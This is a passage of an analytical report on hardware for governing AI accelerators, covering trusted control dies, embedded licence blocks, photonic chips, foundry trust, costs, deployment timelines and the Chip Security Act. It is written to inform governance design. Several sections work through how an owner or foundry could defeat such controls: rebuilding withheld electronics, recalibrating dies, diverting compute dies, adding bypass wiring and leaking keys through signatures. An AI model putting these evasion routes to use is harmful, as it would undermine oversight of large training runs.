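Suppose an owner has removed the trusted die that controlled a photonic die like the one in PACE, which has a 64 × 64 array. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to rebuild such a machine's electronics, so the following assessment is an inference from other photonic systems.

| Withheld function | Likely replacement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Laser light | Commercial laser | Little |
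| Temperature control | Commercial cooler and controller | Little |
| Converting inputs and outputs | Commercial converter boards and amplifiers | Power use, and 64 channels in each direction |
| Moving data between multiplications | FPGA | Lower speed |
| Setting the weights | Custom control die | Thousands of closely spaced connections |
| Calibration data | New measurements of the same die | Time, skill and access to the die's inputs and outputs |

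Small photonic processors already run on commercial electronics. *Broadband physical layer cognitive radio with an integrated photonic processor* describes a chip whose settings come from off-the-shelf current sources and an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist controller board. One USB cable carries the commands and the power. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* describes an array with nine inputs and three outputs that runs on a faster commercial board, whose converters produce 4 billion samples a second and read 2 billion. The array recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits and 72% of a sample of small colour photographs.

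Performance would suffer. In its fastest mode, the nine-input processor's results were off by about 19%, and averaging four measurements reduced this to 11%. Its estimated efficiency is 0.022 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 5.65 for Nvidia's H200, though the H200 figure assumes matrices with many zeros. A larger array would use its converters better because it has more weights per input or output. A 64 × 64 array has 32, while the nine-input array has 2.25 (27 weights for 12 inputs and outputs). If power grew only with the number of inputs and outputs, efficiency would rise about 14-fold to 0.31, still only about one-eighteenth of the H200's. An owner who could get smuggled digital accelerators would probably prefer them.

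The number of connections is a bigger obstacle than the converters. According to *Integrated electronic controller for dynamic self-configuration of photonic circuits*, each optical device in a typical photonic circuit needs two or three connections to its controller, so 4,096 weights would need about 8,000 to 12,000. Wires around the edge of a chip can't provide that many. The owner would need a die that sits face to face with the photonic one and has contacts in exactly the same places, and no catalogue part would fit. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in PACE, where a 28 nm control die is only micrometres from the optical components.

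A state could probably make a replacement control die. According to *Integrated electronic controller for dynamic self-configuration of photonic circuits*, mature processes below 100 nm should be good enough for a control die that matches the optical components one for one, although nobody has yet demonstrated one that can fully program a photonic chip. This suggests that a trusted factory at 65 or 90 nm could make the trusted die, but a state that can make photonic compute dies very likely has access to such a factory too.

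### Calibration data unique to one die

The trusted die could also hold the calibration data. PACE stores tables that translate each number into the right converter setting, and Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 7.61 bits using these tables. An owner without the tables would get poor results even with a perfect copy of the control die.

Tables from another die of the same design would not be much help. Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint*, compared two nominally identical processors, each with 72 adjustable interferometers. Small manufacturing differences shift the phase of the light in each interferometer, and the shifts in the two processors differed by 0.53 radians on average. The light that a simple interferometer lets through is

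T = (1 + cos φ) / 2

where φ is the phase difference between its two paths. An interferometer set to let through half the light has φ = π/2. If φ is off by 0.53 radians, it lets through about 25% or 75% instead.

Arnal Martínez and colleagues then corrected one processor for all the phase differences, to see whether it could imitate the other. They gave both processors the same settings and turned each one's output into 26 bits. The correction reduced the share of bits that differed from 44.5% to 29.1%, but repeated readings of a single processor differed in only about 3%. The remaining difference came from the components that split the light, optical losses and the detectors. An owner therefore can't get a complete calibration by correcting the phases alone.

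But the owner has the compute die and can measure it. Arnal Martínez and colleagues had to measure every phase before they could correct it. *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes* (2026) says stable operation requires reliable calibration, and cites earlier work that calibrated a similar chip with external detectors. *LightIN* describes a chip with 40 programmable cells and no internal monitoring detectors. Its developers were still able to test it and configure it to a precision of 6.22 bits.

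The measurements might take only about two hours for a 64 × 64 array. This rough estimate assumes that the owner tries 30 settings for each of the 4,096 weights and that each setting takes 62 milliseconds, the time the nine-input processor needs to load a full set of weights. Interactions between neighbouring components could make the measurements take much longer. PACE should be one of the easier cases, since Liu and colleagues say its design simplifies precise calibration. Lightmatter's processor, with about a million photonic elements, would take three weeks at the same rate if the owner could adjust only one element at a time.

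Withholding calibration data would therefore slow an owner down, but it wouldn't stop one with a photonics laboratory. Withholding the data is more useful if the settings change often. If temperature and ageing make the calibration tables inaccurate within days, an owner of 10,000 accelerators would have to keep recalibrating all of them, though automatic equipment could do much of that work.

A fingerprint could also tie the control die to its photonic partner. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (2023) describes putting fingerprint circuits in both a photonic accelerator and its companion electronic chip to bind the two together. The electronic chip could then be set to work only with its original photonic die. But a photonic die with no logic can't check which electronic chip it is connected to, so the owner could still pair it with a new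 one.

### Petrie's embedded off-switches

Petrie proposes spreading thousands of licence-checking blocks across the chip, so that there is no separate component to remove. Each block has its own random number and allowance. A block could contain, for instance, the switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the block has no permission, the data stops there.

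The blocks would add relatively few transistors to a large chip. Most of each block is a signature checker with about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. At 40,000 transistors per block, ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Distributing security blocks across the chip avoids a single point of failure. To use the whole chip, an attacker has to get past nearly every block without damaging the logic beside it. If each attempt has an independent 99.9% chance of success, the chance of getting past all 10,000 blocks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. With one separate trusted die, the same success rate would give the attacker a 99.9% chance of bypassing it. Petrie would place the security transistors directly beside the logic they control, and notes that the features of the newest chips are smaller than most circuit-editing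 tools can resolve.

A flaw common to all the blocks would undo this advantage, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. Some would use a different type of signature, some would use AES with secret keys, and others would use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits and request 50 of them each time it needed a licence. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next request. If the block accepted one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible answers would take about a year.

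The design works best on the largest digital chips and less well on smaller ones. On an older accelerator with 2 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 20% of the transistors. Limiting the blocks to 0.5% of the transistors would leave room for only 250, and circuit-editing tools can work more easily on the older chip's larger features. A photonic die without transistors can't contain any of these blocks.

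### Off-switches from an untrusted foundry

Ten thousand blocks give little protection against the foundry that makes them. A foundry works from the complete layout, so it could change the blocks to accept any licence, or replace the authority's public key with the owner's. It would only have to make the change once, in the masks that print the circuits, to affect every chip. The calculation above assumes that an attacker has to defeat each block separately on a finished chip, but the foundry doesn't have to.

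Petrie considers attackers who control design or manufacturing, and proposes to audit the design and then take apart and image a random sample of finished chips. If the foundry altered 5% of the chips, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it altered the masks, every chip in the sample would show the change. The inspectors would still have to recognise the change among 80 billion transistors, and they would need a copy of the layout that they trust for comparison. Petrie also suggests giving the blocks several different layouts. The foundry would then have to alter each version, so the inspectors would have more alterations to find.

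One argument for the separate die is that its circuits come from a trusted factory, so nobody has to search an advanced chip for changes to them. This is a good argument for attestation, but for licensing it depends on what the trusted die supplies. If it sends only a permission signal, the circuit that obeys the signal is on the compute die, and the hostile foundry can alter that circuit just as it could alter Petrie's blocks. The separate die has a real advantage only if it controls something the compute die can't provide, such as power or the conversion of optical signals.

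Supporters of embedded blocks could answer that a separate die lets the owner attack the package, where tampering is easier. Petrie and Aarne similarly say that an attacker may find it easier to separate governance hardware from the accelerator if it was added after manufacture. Signals that stay inside the main chip are also harder to change.

A separate component is easier to audit and reuse, and it could also be deployed sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add governance hardware to all the leading accelerators. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Hardware that fits existing accelerators could arrive sooner. A die inside the package would probably take an intermediate amount of time, because it needs a new package but not always a new compute die.

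The choice therefore depends mostly on whether the foundry is trusted. For a large digital accelerator from a foundry that everyone trusts, embedded blocks look clearly better. If the foundry is suspect, controlling power through a trusted interposer seems more promising, though an owner who can repackage the die could still defeat it. An accelerator could also have both, with a trusted die issuing the permissions that the embedded blocks check.

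### When the trusted die breaks

A design that disables the compute die when an owner removes the trusted die will also disable it when a lawful owner's trusted die fails. If a data centre had 10,000 accelerators and 0.5% of their trusted dies failed each year, it would lose about 50 accelerators a year, or one a week, although their compute dies still worked. Large clusters already have to cope with broken accelerators, so these failures would add expense but would not be a disaster. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include few false alarms, regular maintenance and clusters that tolerate partial hardware failure.

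Fewer accelerators would be lost if each package had two trusted dies and either one could keep the accelerator running. If the dies failed independently, both would fail in the same year in about 0.0025% of packages, or about one accelerator every four years in this data centre. But an attacker would need to compromise only one of the two dies.

The package could instead allow a grace period after a failure. A week would give a lawful owner time to move the work elsewhere, but it would also give an owner a reason to break the trusted dies on purpose. If each of the 10,000 accelerators does 10¹⁵ operations a second, a week at full speed is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run, so a week's grace would allow more than half of that. An hour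 would be much safer and still long enough to save the work in progress.

A grace period also needs a compute die that can run alone for a while. A modified compute die could use up an allowance it had already received. If the trusted die supplies the clock or converts the data, the accelerator stops as soon as the trusted die stops working. This matters less to the owner of a photonic machine, because the machine already stops when its electronic die breaks. A trusted die that replaced part of the electronic die would add little to that risk, but an extra die would be another component that can fail.

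Embedded blocks can fail too, and there are thousands of them. If faults are spread evenly over the transistors, blocks that make up 0.5% of the chip should cause about 0.5% of its faults. A design error in the blocks would be more serious, because it could disable every chip of that model. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could prevent legitimate use, and expects the usual testing of chip components to keep that risk low.

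Lawful users can also lose access when nothing in the package is broken. If the network fails, new licences can't arrive. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But the allowance in each block returns to zero when the power goes off, so a power cut during a network failure would stop the whole data centre no matter how long its licences had left to run. A separate trusted die could handle this better by keeping an unexpired licence in permanent memory and issuing new permissions locally, as long as it had a reliable clock and the owner couldn't restore a licence that the accelerator had already used up.

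Some data centres have no outside network connection, for security reasons. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to renew its licences, but 10,000 blocks at 16 bytes each would need 160 kilobytes. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so an operator could reasonably worry that the chip was leaking secrets. A trusted die would need to send only one random number for the whole package.

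Some failures would be permanent. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when it detects tampering, which would be useful against an owner who doesn't mind being caught. With one false alarm per 1,000 accelerators a year, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would lose ten working ones each year. Petrie also discusses what would happen if the keys that sign licences were destroyed. If every copy were lost, no chip could ever receive a licence again, so the authority would need encrypted backups in several places.

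If the trusted die breaks, the owner would usually have to replace the whole package, because few owners could replace only that die and have the new one paired with the old compute die. The supplier should probably require the owner to return the broken package, since it still contains a working compute die but no working trusted die to govern it.

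## Making the trusted die and joining it to the compute die

A compute die can end up without a working trusted die to govern it if its package is broken, but every compute die also starts out that way, because the two dies come from different factories and are joined only at assembly. Several companies handle the dies before and during assembly, and each has a chance to swap, copy or divert them.

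| Step | Who holds the trusted die | Who holds the compute die | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Trusted foundry | Untrusted foundry | Alter the compute dies or make extra ones |
| Wafer test | Trusted foundry or a test company | Untrusted foundry or a test company | Report working dies as failures and sell them |
| Key installation | Usually the wafer tester | Its maker, if the die can hold a key | Copy keys or register false ones |
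| Transport | Carriers and warehouses | Carriers, warehouses and distributors | Steal dies or substitute others |
| Assembly | Integrator | Integrator | Leave out the trusted die, or add wiring that bypasses it |
| Final test | Integrator or a test company | Integrator or a test company | File a false record of which dies are in the package |

A trusted foundry protects the trusted die during fabrication, and perhaps during wafer test and key installation. It never handles the compute die, and it loses control of the trusted die once that die leaves the foundry.

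### What "trusted" means officially

The US Defense Department has run a certification scheme for chip suppliers since 2004. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), which manages the scheme, describes trust on its *Trusted Supplier Program* page as confidence that comes from assessing the people and processes behind a chip. A trusted supplier has to keep an unbroken chain of custody, prevent tampering, protect chips from reverse engineering and avoid any reasonable threat to supply. Accreditation covers security clearances for staff and buildings, configuration management, process controls, and internal and external audits, according to *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024).

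Accreditation is therefore evidence about a factory and doesn't prove that a particular die is free of Trojans. It is also partly meant to keep secrets. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) describes the trusted foundry service as an overlay on GlobalFoundries' commercial production that protects classified information from disclosure. A governance die's design, however, could be public. Only its keys have to stay secret, but the relying party needs strong evidence that nobody changed the circuits. The custody and tampering rules would be more useful for this than the secrecy rules.

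The accredited foundries are behind the leading edge, for reasons Blessing (2025) explains in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*. The department initially relied on IBM as its only secure foundry, and IBM's chip factories passed to GlobalFoundries in 2015. GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nm in 2018, and in 2023 it received a new ten-year contract for chips at 12 nm and larger. For more advanced chips, the department awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 under the Secure Enclave programme.

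This limit hardly matters for a trusted die. Chesebrough's chart of the processes available from trusted suppliers ranges from 3 micrometres to 12 nm, and includes the 65 and 90 nm processes that Williams and colleagues proposed for a trusted interposer. Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) reports that the accreditation of GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta, New York, covers its 12 nm process. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* says the company is also bringing a 40 nm process with very low standby power to New York, which could suit a die that has to keep a clock running while the accelerator is off.

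For a time, the department planned to replace trusted foundries with "quantifiable assurance", which relies on measurements and records from commercial production. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the plan was behind schedule. The Air Force's *MQA Report*, from an expert panel that reviewed the approach in 2023, was more optimistic. It noted that commercial chip companies already use such methods for quality control, and that the department was exploring them for a chip in its next satellite navigation receivers.

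The current rules combine both approaches. DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) tells military organisations to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. Otherwise they can rely on evidence about the chip, such as test results and security features, or on another method that the head of the organisation approves. In August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on protecting custom chips during design and manufacture. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, reports that the guidance still requires accredited processes unless a programme requests a waiver, and that it recommends extra checks whenever a step happens outside the accredited chain.

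The NSA guidance mainly covers single-die packages, though parts of it may also apply to multi-chip modules and 3D packages. A manufacturer could therefore follow it for the trusted die and still have little official guidance on safely joining that die to one from an untrusted foundry.

### Making the trusted die and installing its key

Suppose the trusted die measures 10 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 6,900 such dies, and if 95% work, the foundry gets about 6,500 good dies and 340 rejects. The foundry should destroy the rejects under supervision, because a die with a broken tamper sensor may still have a working signature circuit.

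The die then needs a private key. Chesebrough lists "personalization or programming" as a separate point at which an attacker could compromise hardware, so an accredited foundry is not enough if someone else installs the keys. With SRI's SHIELD dielets, the operator of the key-loading equipment could have copied the keys. A larger die could avoid this by generating its own key pair. The tester would then send only the public key to a registry.

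This depends on a good source of random numbers. If a flaw left only 32 truly random bits in each key, a key could have only about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who knew about the flaw and could test a million keys a second would need at most 72 minutes to find the key.

A dishonest tester could also register a public key whose private key is on a laptop, which could then sign reports as if it were a trusted die. To make this harder, the registry could compare the number of registered keys with the foundry's count of good dies. The tester might get around this check by declaring one good die a reject and registering the laptop's key in its place. The integrator would then receive one fewer die than the registry lists, so it should challenge every die on arrival and report any key that has no die.

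Once a die has a registered key, it is fairly safe in transit. A counterfeit fails the integrator's challenge, and if a genuine die goes missing, the registry can mark its key as invalid. A compute die with a private key could get similar protection, as long as its maker is honest.

An analog or photonic die without cryptography is harder to track. The integrator can measure its physical fingerprint, but has nothing to compare it with unless someone reliable measured the same die earlier. Ordinary testing may not help much either, because, as Vashistha and colleagues point out, a package designer usually has neither the layout nor the test patterns of a die it buys, so only the company that designed the die can check it thoroughly. Distributors could sell the integrator used dies, clones, or dies that failed their specification.

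### How the integrator binds the two identities

Before assembly, nothing connects a particular trusted die to a particular compute die. The integrator creates that connection, perhaps as follows:

1. It checks the trusted die's key against the registry.
2. It mounts both dies in the package and switches on the power.
3. The trusted die reads the compute die's certificate, or measures its fingerprint, and stores the result permanently.
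4. The trusted die signs a record that contains both identities and the package's serial number. The integrator signs it too and sends it to the registry.
5. The trusted die permanently disables its pairing function.
6. A tester withholds permission and checks that the accelerator stops, then grants permission and checks that it runs.

Ordinary factory tests check whether a product works, so a normal production line might omit the first half of step 6. Without that test, a package would pass even if its trusted die had no control over the accelerator.

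The relying party must trust the integrator on much of this. At step 3, the trusted die accepts whatever is wired to it, so a dishonest integrator could connect a small decoy die and leave the real accelerator ungoverned. It could also pair the right dies but add a second set of wires to the compute die. In both cases, all the signatures in the record would be valid, and using a better foundry for the trusted die would not prevent either attack.

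DMEA accredits packaging, assembly and test services as well as foundries, so accreditation can also cover joining the dies. Chesebrough (2023) counted 193 accredited services in nine areas. The chipmaker SkyWater has accreditation for an advanced packaging plant in Florida. The relying party could require an accredited plant to join the dies, but the maker of the compute die would then have to send its dies there.

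A US military project called SHIP came close to this arrangement. Vashistha and colleagues describe its plan to put special-purpose government chips in the same package as commercial Intel products, such as processors and configurable chips. The project is a useful precedent for assembling the dies. However, Intel and the government were cooperating, and the government would use the finished packages itself, so the project is weak evidence about cases where the compute die's maker or owner wants the trusted die to fail.

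Inspection could expose some kinds of cheating by an integrator, but the relevant features are small and hidden. Vashistha and colleagues note that acoustic microscopes can't detect the tiny solder bumps between a die and an interposer. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a government research project that is developing 3D imaging of features below a chip's surface, partly for security. Better imaging would let inspectors check more packages without destroying them.

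### Dividing one die between two foundries

Split manufacturing is another way to combine a trusted foundry with an untrusted one. An advanced, untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the finest wires just above them, then sends the unfinished wafers to a trusted foundry, which adds the upper layers of wiring. The untrusted foundry never receives the complete layout, so it can't easily steal the design, sell working copies or decide where to put a Trojan.

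The protection depends on how well the first foundry can guess the missing wires. Design software tends to place connected circuits close together, which provides clues. Split manufacturing protects better against copying than against sabotage, because copying a chip requires guessing every missing wire correctly, while a Trojan may depend on only a few. Suppose a chip has 100 missing wires and the foundry has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly, independently of the others. Its chance of guessing all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, but a Trojan that depends on only three of the wires would have a 73% chance of working.

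Adding the compute die's upper wiring at a second foundry would help with governance in one respect. A die stolen from the first foundry wouldn't work without that wiring, whereas a compute die made for a two-die package is complete when it leaves the foundry. However, a designer working with the owner would have the full layout and could ask another factory to finish the wafers.

Split manufacturing also requires close cooperation between the factories. The trusted foundry has to align its wires with features another company has printed, and its machines have to be able to handle that company's wafers. IBM did something similar for HERMES when it added memory cells to 14 nm wafers it had bought, so this kind of handover is possible. With two separate dies, each factory can finish and test its own product, and only the contacts between the dies have to match. Split manufacturing looks more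 suitable for a cooperative designer who distrusts its foundry, while a separate die looks more suitable for a relying party that also distrusts the designer.

### Where packaging plants are

Most advanced packaging capacity is in East Asia, though comparable figures for different countries are hard to find. Taiwan is particularly important because TSMC packages many of the leading AI accelerators there.

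The United States has spent more on chip factories than on packaging. GAO reports that by July 2026 the Commerce Department had funded 49 semiconductor projects, of which 33 included chip manufacturing and nine included assembly, testing or packaging. The most recent packaging award was $3 million for a plant that handles power semiconductors, which are not AI chips.

The US government has paid out little of the money it awarded for advanced packaging research. In January 2025, the Commerce Department awarded $100 million each to three projects. It cancelled one award in April 2026 before paying anything. Another project received about $11.3 million and stopped work after the payments ended, and the third has received nothing. In July 2026, officials were still deciding what to do with the two remaining awards. GAO warns that without a detailed plan for its chip research programmes, the United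 States could remain reliant on other countries.

A trusted die that exchanges only reports and permissions needs few contacts, so an integrator could mount it with ordinary packaging methods, which many more plants can use. But a large AI accelerator usually needs advanced packaging to connect it to its memory. The trusted die would probably have to be shipped to the plant that does this, and the relying party may not have chosen that plant or even the country it is in.

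The trusted factory could partly solve this by shipping its die already mounted on an interposer. An integrator who wanted to leave the trusted die out would then have to find another interposer. This would also give the relying party some control over the wiring without requiring a complete packaging plant in a trusted country.

### The added cost

The added cost per working package is approximately

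ΔC = (T + P + E) / y + V × (1 − y) / y

where T is the price of the trusted die, P is the extra cost of a larger package, E is the cost of pairing and extra tests, and V is the cost of making the package without the trusted die. The yield y is the share of packages that survive the extra steps. The second term is the cost of the good compute dies, memory and packages that the manufacturer loses when something goes wrong with the trusted die.

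No prices for such a package seem to have been published, so all values here are assumptions. If a trusted foundry charges $10,000 for a wafer with 6,500 good dies, each die costs about $1.50. Let T be $10, to allow for cutting, key installation and secure transport, and let P and E be $20 each. The table compares a large accelerator that costs $5,000 to make with a simple one that costs $200.

| Yield of the extra steps | Added to a $5,000 package | Added to a $200 package |
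|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | $55 (1.1%) | $50 (25%) |
| 99% | $101 (2.0%) | $53 (26%) |
| 95% | $316 (6.3%) | $63 (32%) |

For the expensive package, yield matters far more than the price of the trusted die. At a 95% yield, the manufacturer loses $263 worth of other parts for each working package. It could avoid most of this loss by mounting the trusted die first and testing it before adding the compute die. If that test caught four-fifths of the faults, the added cost would fall from $316 to just over $100. For the cheap package, most of the added cost is direct, so a better yield would save little.

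Design costs could exceed all of these. If designing and certifying the trusted die cost $20 million, that would add $200 to the cost of each package in a run of 100,000. That is 4% of the cost of the large accelerator and as much as the whole cost of the simple one. Over a million packages, it would add $20 each. The economic case for a trusted die therefore depends heavily on using the same design with many compute dies.

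### Compute dies that leave before assembly

Someone can divert a compute die from the supply chain before a trusted die is attached to it. Petrie and Aarne say this is harder when the governance circuits are part of the accelerator, because both are on the same mask. Every die produced then contains the governance circuits, including any that are stolen. They also warn that governance hardware added after manufacture may need extra supply chain security.

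If an untrusted foundry makes 1,000 wafers with 60 compute dies each, and 70% of the dies work, it has 42,000 good ones. It could report a yield of 65%, deliver 39,000 and keep 3,000. Outsiders can hardly tell that the reported yield is false, because yields vary and foundries treat them as trade secrets.

Auditors could ask the foundry for the rejects. At the reported yield there should be 21,000, but the foundry would have only 18,000 broken dies. It might make up the difference with dies from other wafers, or grind up the rejects so that nobody could count them. The auditors should therefore insist on whole dies and test a sample. But the foundry could also run about 70 extra wafers and keep all the good dies from them. The auditors could detect this only by monitoring how many blank wafers enter the factory.

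A shared mask offers less protection if the foundry is hostile. The foundry could print some wafers from an altered mask and sell the dies as ungoverned accelerators. This would require some design work, whereas diverting finished compute dies requires none. A shared mask is most useful when the foundry is honest and the danger comes from carriers, distributors or integrators.

A diverted compute die is valuable only if it works without the trusted die and can be packaged. A large AI accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory and an advanced packaging line, and few companies supply either. A compute die made on an older process may need only an ordinary package and standard memory chips, so it is probably easier to divert. Other governance proposals are also least likely to cover these older-process dies.

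### How long deployment would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators, starting from when manufacturers begin serious work on it. This includes one to four years for design changes, which is only a rough guess. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, though some sources say major changes take about three years.

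The remaining 2.7 to 3.9 years come from an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI of how quickly new generations of Nvidia accelerators replace old ones. This part depends on installed computing power continuing to grow rapidly. Petrie and Aarne report that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate it would grow 9.5-fold in 2.7 years and 26-fold in 3.9. If all the growth came from new accelerators and owners kept the old ones, the old ones' share of the total would fall to about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9.

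With growth of only 1.5-fold a year, reaching the same shares would take about 5.5 and 8 years, and one to four years of design work would bring the total to 6.5 to 12 years. Even with the faster growth, if manufacturers started work in January 2027, the new hardware would not displace the old until between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment at scale by 2027, before most of the data centres planned for this decade are complete.

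If a separate trusted die reduced the design stage to between one and two years, the total would be 3.7 to 5.9 years. Owners would still have to replace their old accelerators, and a die inside the package can't speed that up.

These estimates apply less well to the analog, photonic and older-process accelerators that most need a separate die. Epoch's analysis assumes that developers abandon old hardware because newer chips are much faster. A buyer who can't get the newest chips may keep older ones as long as they work, so ungoverned accelerators of this kind could remain in use much longer than four years.

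## Who would have to trust the trusted die

Having the die made at an accredited foundry may satisfy the relying party, which mainly fears evasion, but the accelerator's owner may regard the same die as a foreign government's device inside its data centre. The owner fears surveillance and remote shutdown, because the die observes the accelerator's work and can stop it.

### Who chooses the foundry and holds the keys

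No government seems to have adopted a scheme of this kind, so the table shows plausible arrangements in three settings.

| Setting | Who would probably choose the foundry | Who would probably hold the licence keys | What the relying party fears | What the owner fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | The exporting government | That government, or the seller under its orders | Smuggling, and use by banned customers | Shutdown in a political dispute, and reports to a foreign government |
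| Domestic regulation | The regulator, or the seller from an approved list | The regulator | Under-reported training runs | Leaked trade secrets and mistaken shutdowns |
| Treaty between rivals | Neither state alone | Several parties together | Secret training by the other state | Spying and shutdown by the other state |

Under export control, even a buyer who doesn't suspect a hidden circuit could fear a shutdown, because the exporter could refuse to renew a licence. If licences last 90 days and renewal dates are spread evenly, half of a data centre's accelerators would stop within 45 days of a refusal. Longer licences would give the buyer more time to find other hardware, but would also let smuggled chips run for longer before they stopped.

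A die that only attests can't stop anything, but it could leak secrets. Even if the buyer read every message before it left the building, a malicious design could hide data in the signatures. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so one message has many valid signatures. The die could try random numbers, about 256 on average, until the last byte of the signature matched a byte it wanted to leak. With one report an hour, a 256-bit key would leak in 32 hours. Some schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, which closes this channel.

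A domestic regulator probably needs a trusted die least. Ansari points out that the EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but relies on those developers to report their own figures. A trusted die could check those figures. If 2,000 accelerators each did 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach the threshold in about 58 days. But cloud providers already keep billing records of who used which accelerators and for how long, and a regulator can demand them by law. The die would add more for companies that run their own data centres, which those records don't cover.

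Rival states have no such intermediary. Petrie and Aarne say there may be nobody whom all the parties would trust to look deeply into their AI programmes. But each state in a treaty is both an owner and a relying party, so it might tolerate a die it dislikes in its own accelerators in return for having the same die in its rival's.

### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia made the H20 accelerator for Chinese customers, with limits that satisfied US export rules. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20 and claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. The summons came less than three months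 after members of the US Congress introduced a bill to track exported chips.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the claim. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the denial as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. Nvidia's post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also opposes adding such features in future, including licensing hardware. Reber cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s, as a warning. The US government planned to split each chip's key between two of its own agencies, so foreign buyers had little reason to trust the chip.

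No technical evidence for the accusation seems to be public. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about the H20 but good evidence of how a buyer's government may react to even a suspected control function. A trusted die would openly contain the functions that Nvidia denied. The buyer would at least know which circuits to examine, whereas nobody can prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no backdoor.

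Nvidia has since become more willing to report where its chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool Nvidia introduced in December 2025, can show which country a chip is in. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that about a year later, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators would have to use the tool. The tool can support audits by the US government. Customers know about the software, so it is not a hidden kill switch, but that may reassure a Chinese regulator less than it does Nvidia.

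### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill from May 2025, is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in March 2026 that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0. In early December, Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

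The most detailed recent version comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the congressman filed for the defence bill in June. It gives the Commerce Department one year to require a mechanism on exported AI chips that can show whether somebody has diverted them. The mechanism could be

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements from an American or otherwise reliable company that it can account for all the chips;
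- location checks by ping;
- anything else that Commerce considers convincing.

A trusted die could qualify under the last of these, but the text doesn't direct Commerce to require one. Nor does it direct Commerce to require kill switches, demand physical changes to hardware for location checks, or apply the rules inside the United States. These clauses limit what Commerce must do but don't clearly forbid it from doing more under other powers.

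In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge is sent must come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, calls this the hardest to evade of the named options. A trusted die could sign the reply, but that would prove only where the trusted die was. A smuggler who separated the two dies could leave the trusted one behind to sign replies.

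The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could comply, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account, but it became more believable when Nvidia later made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

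The Act would only locate chips, not introduce licensing. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would make each advanced processor check its licence before it operates. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), writing as a non-specialist, calculates from the committee's version that stronger mechanisms under the Act might not become compulsory until about four years after it passes. The June text has the same deadlines, so if the Act passed in December 2026, those mechanisms might not be compulsory until about December 2030.

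No American rule requiring location checks seems to be in force yet. Eastland mentions a Commerce rule from November 2026, but that rule restricts Chinese firms' access to large clusters of chips.

### Photonic, analog and older-process accelerators

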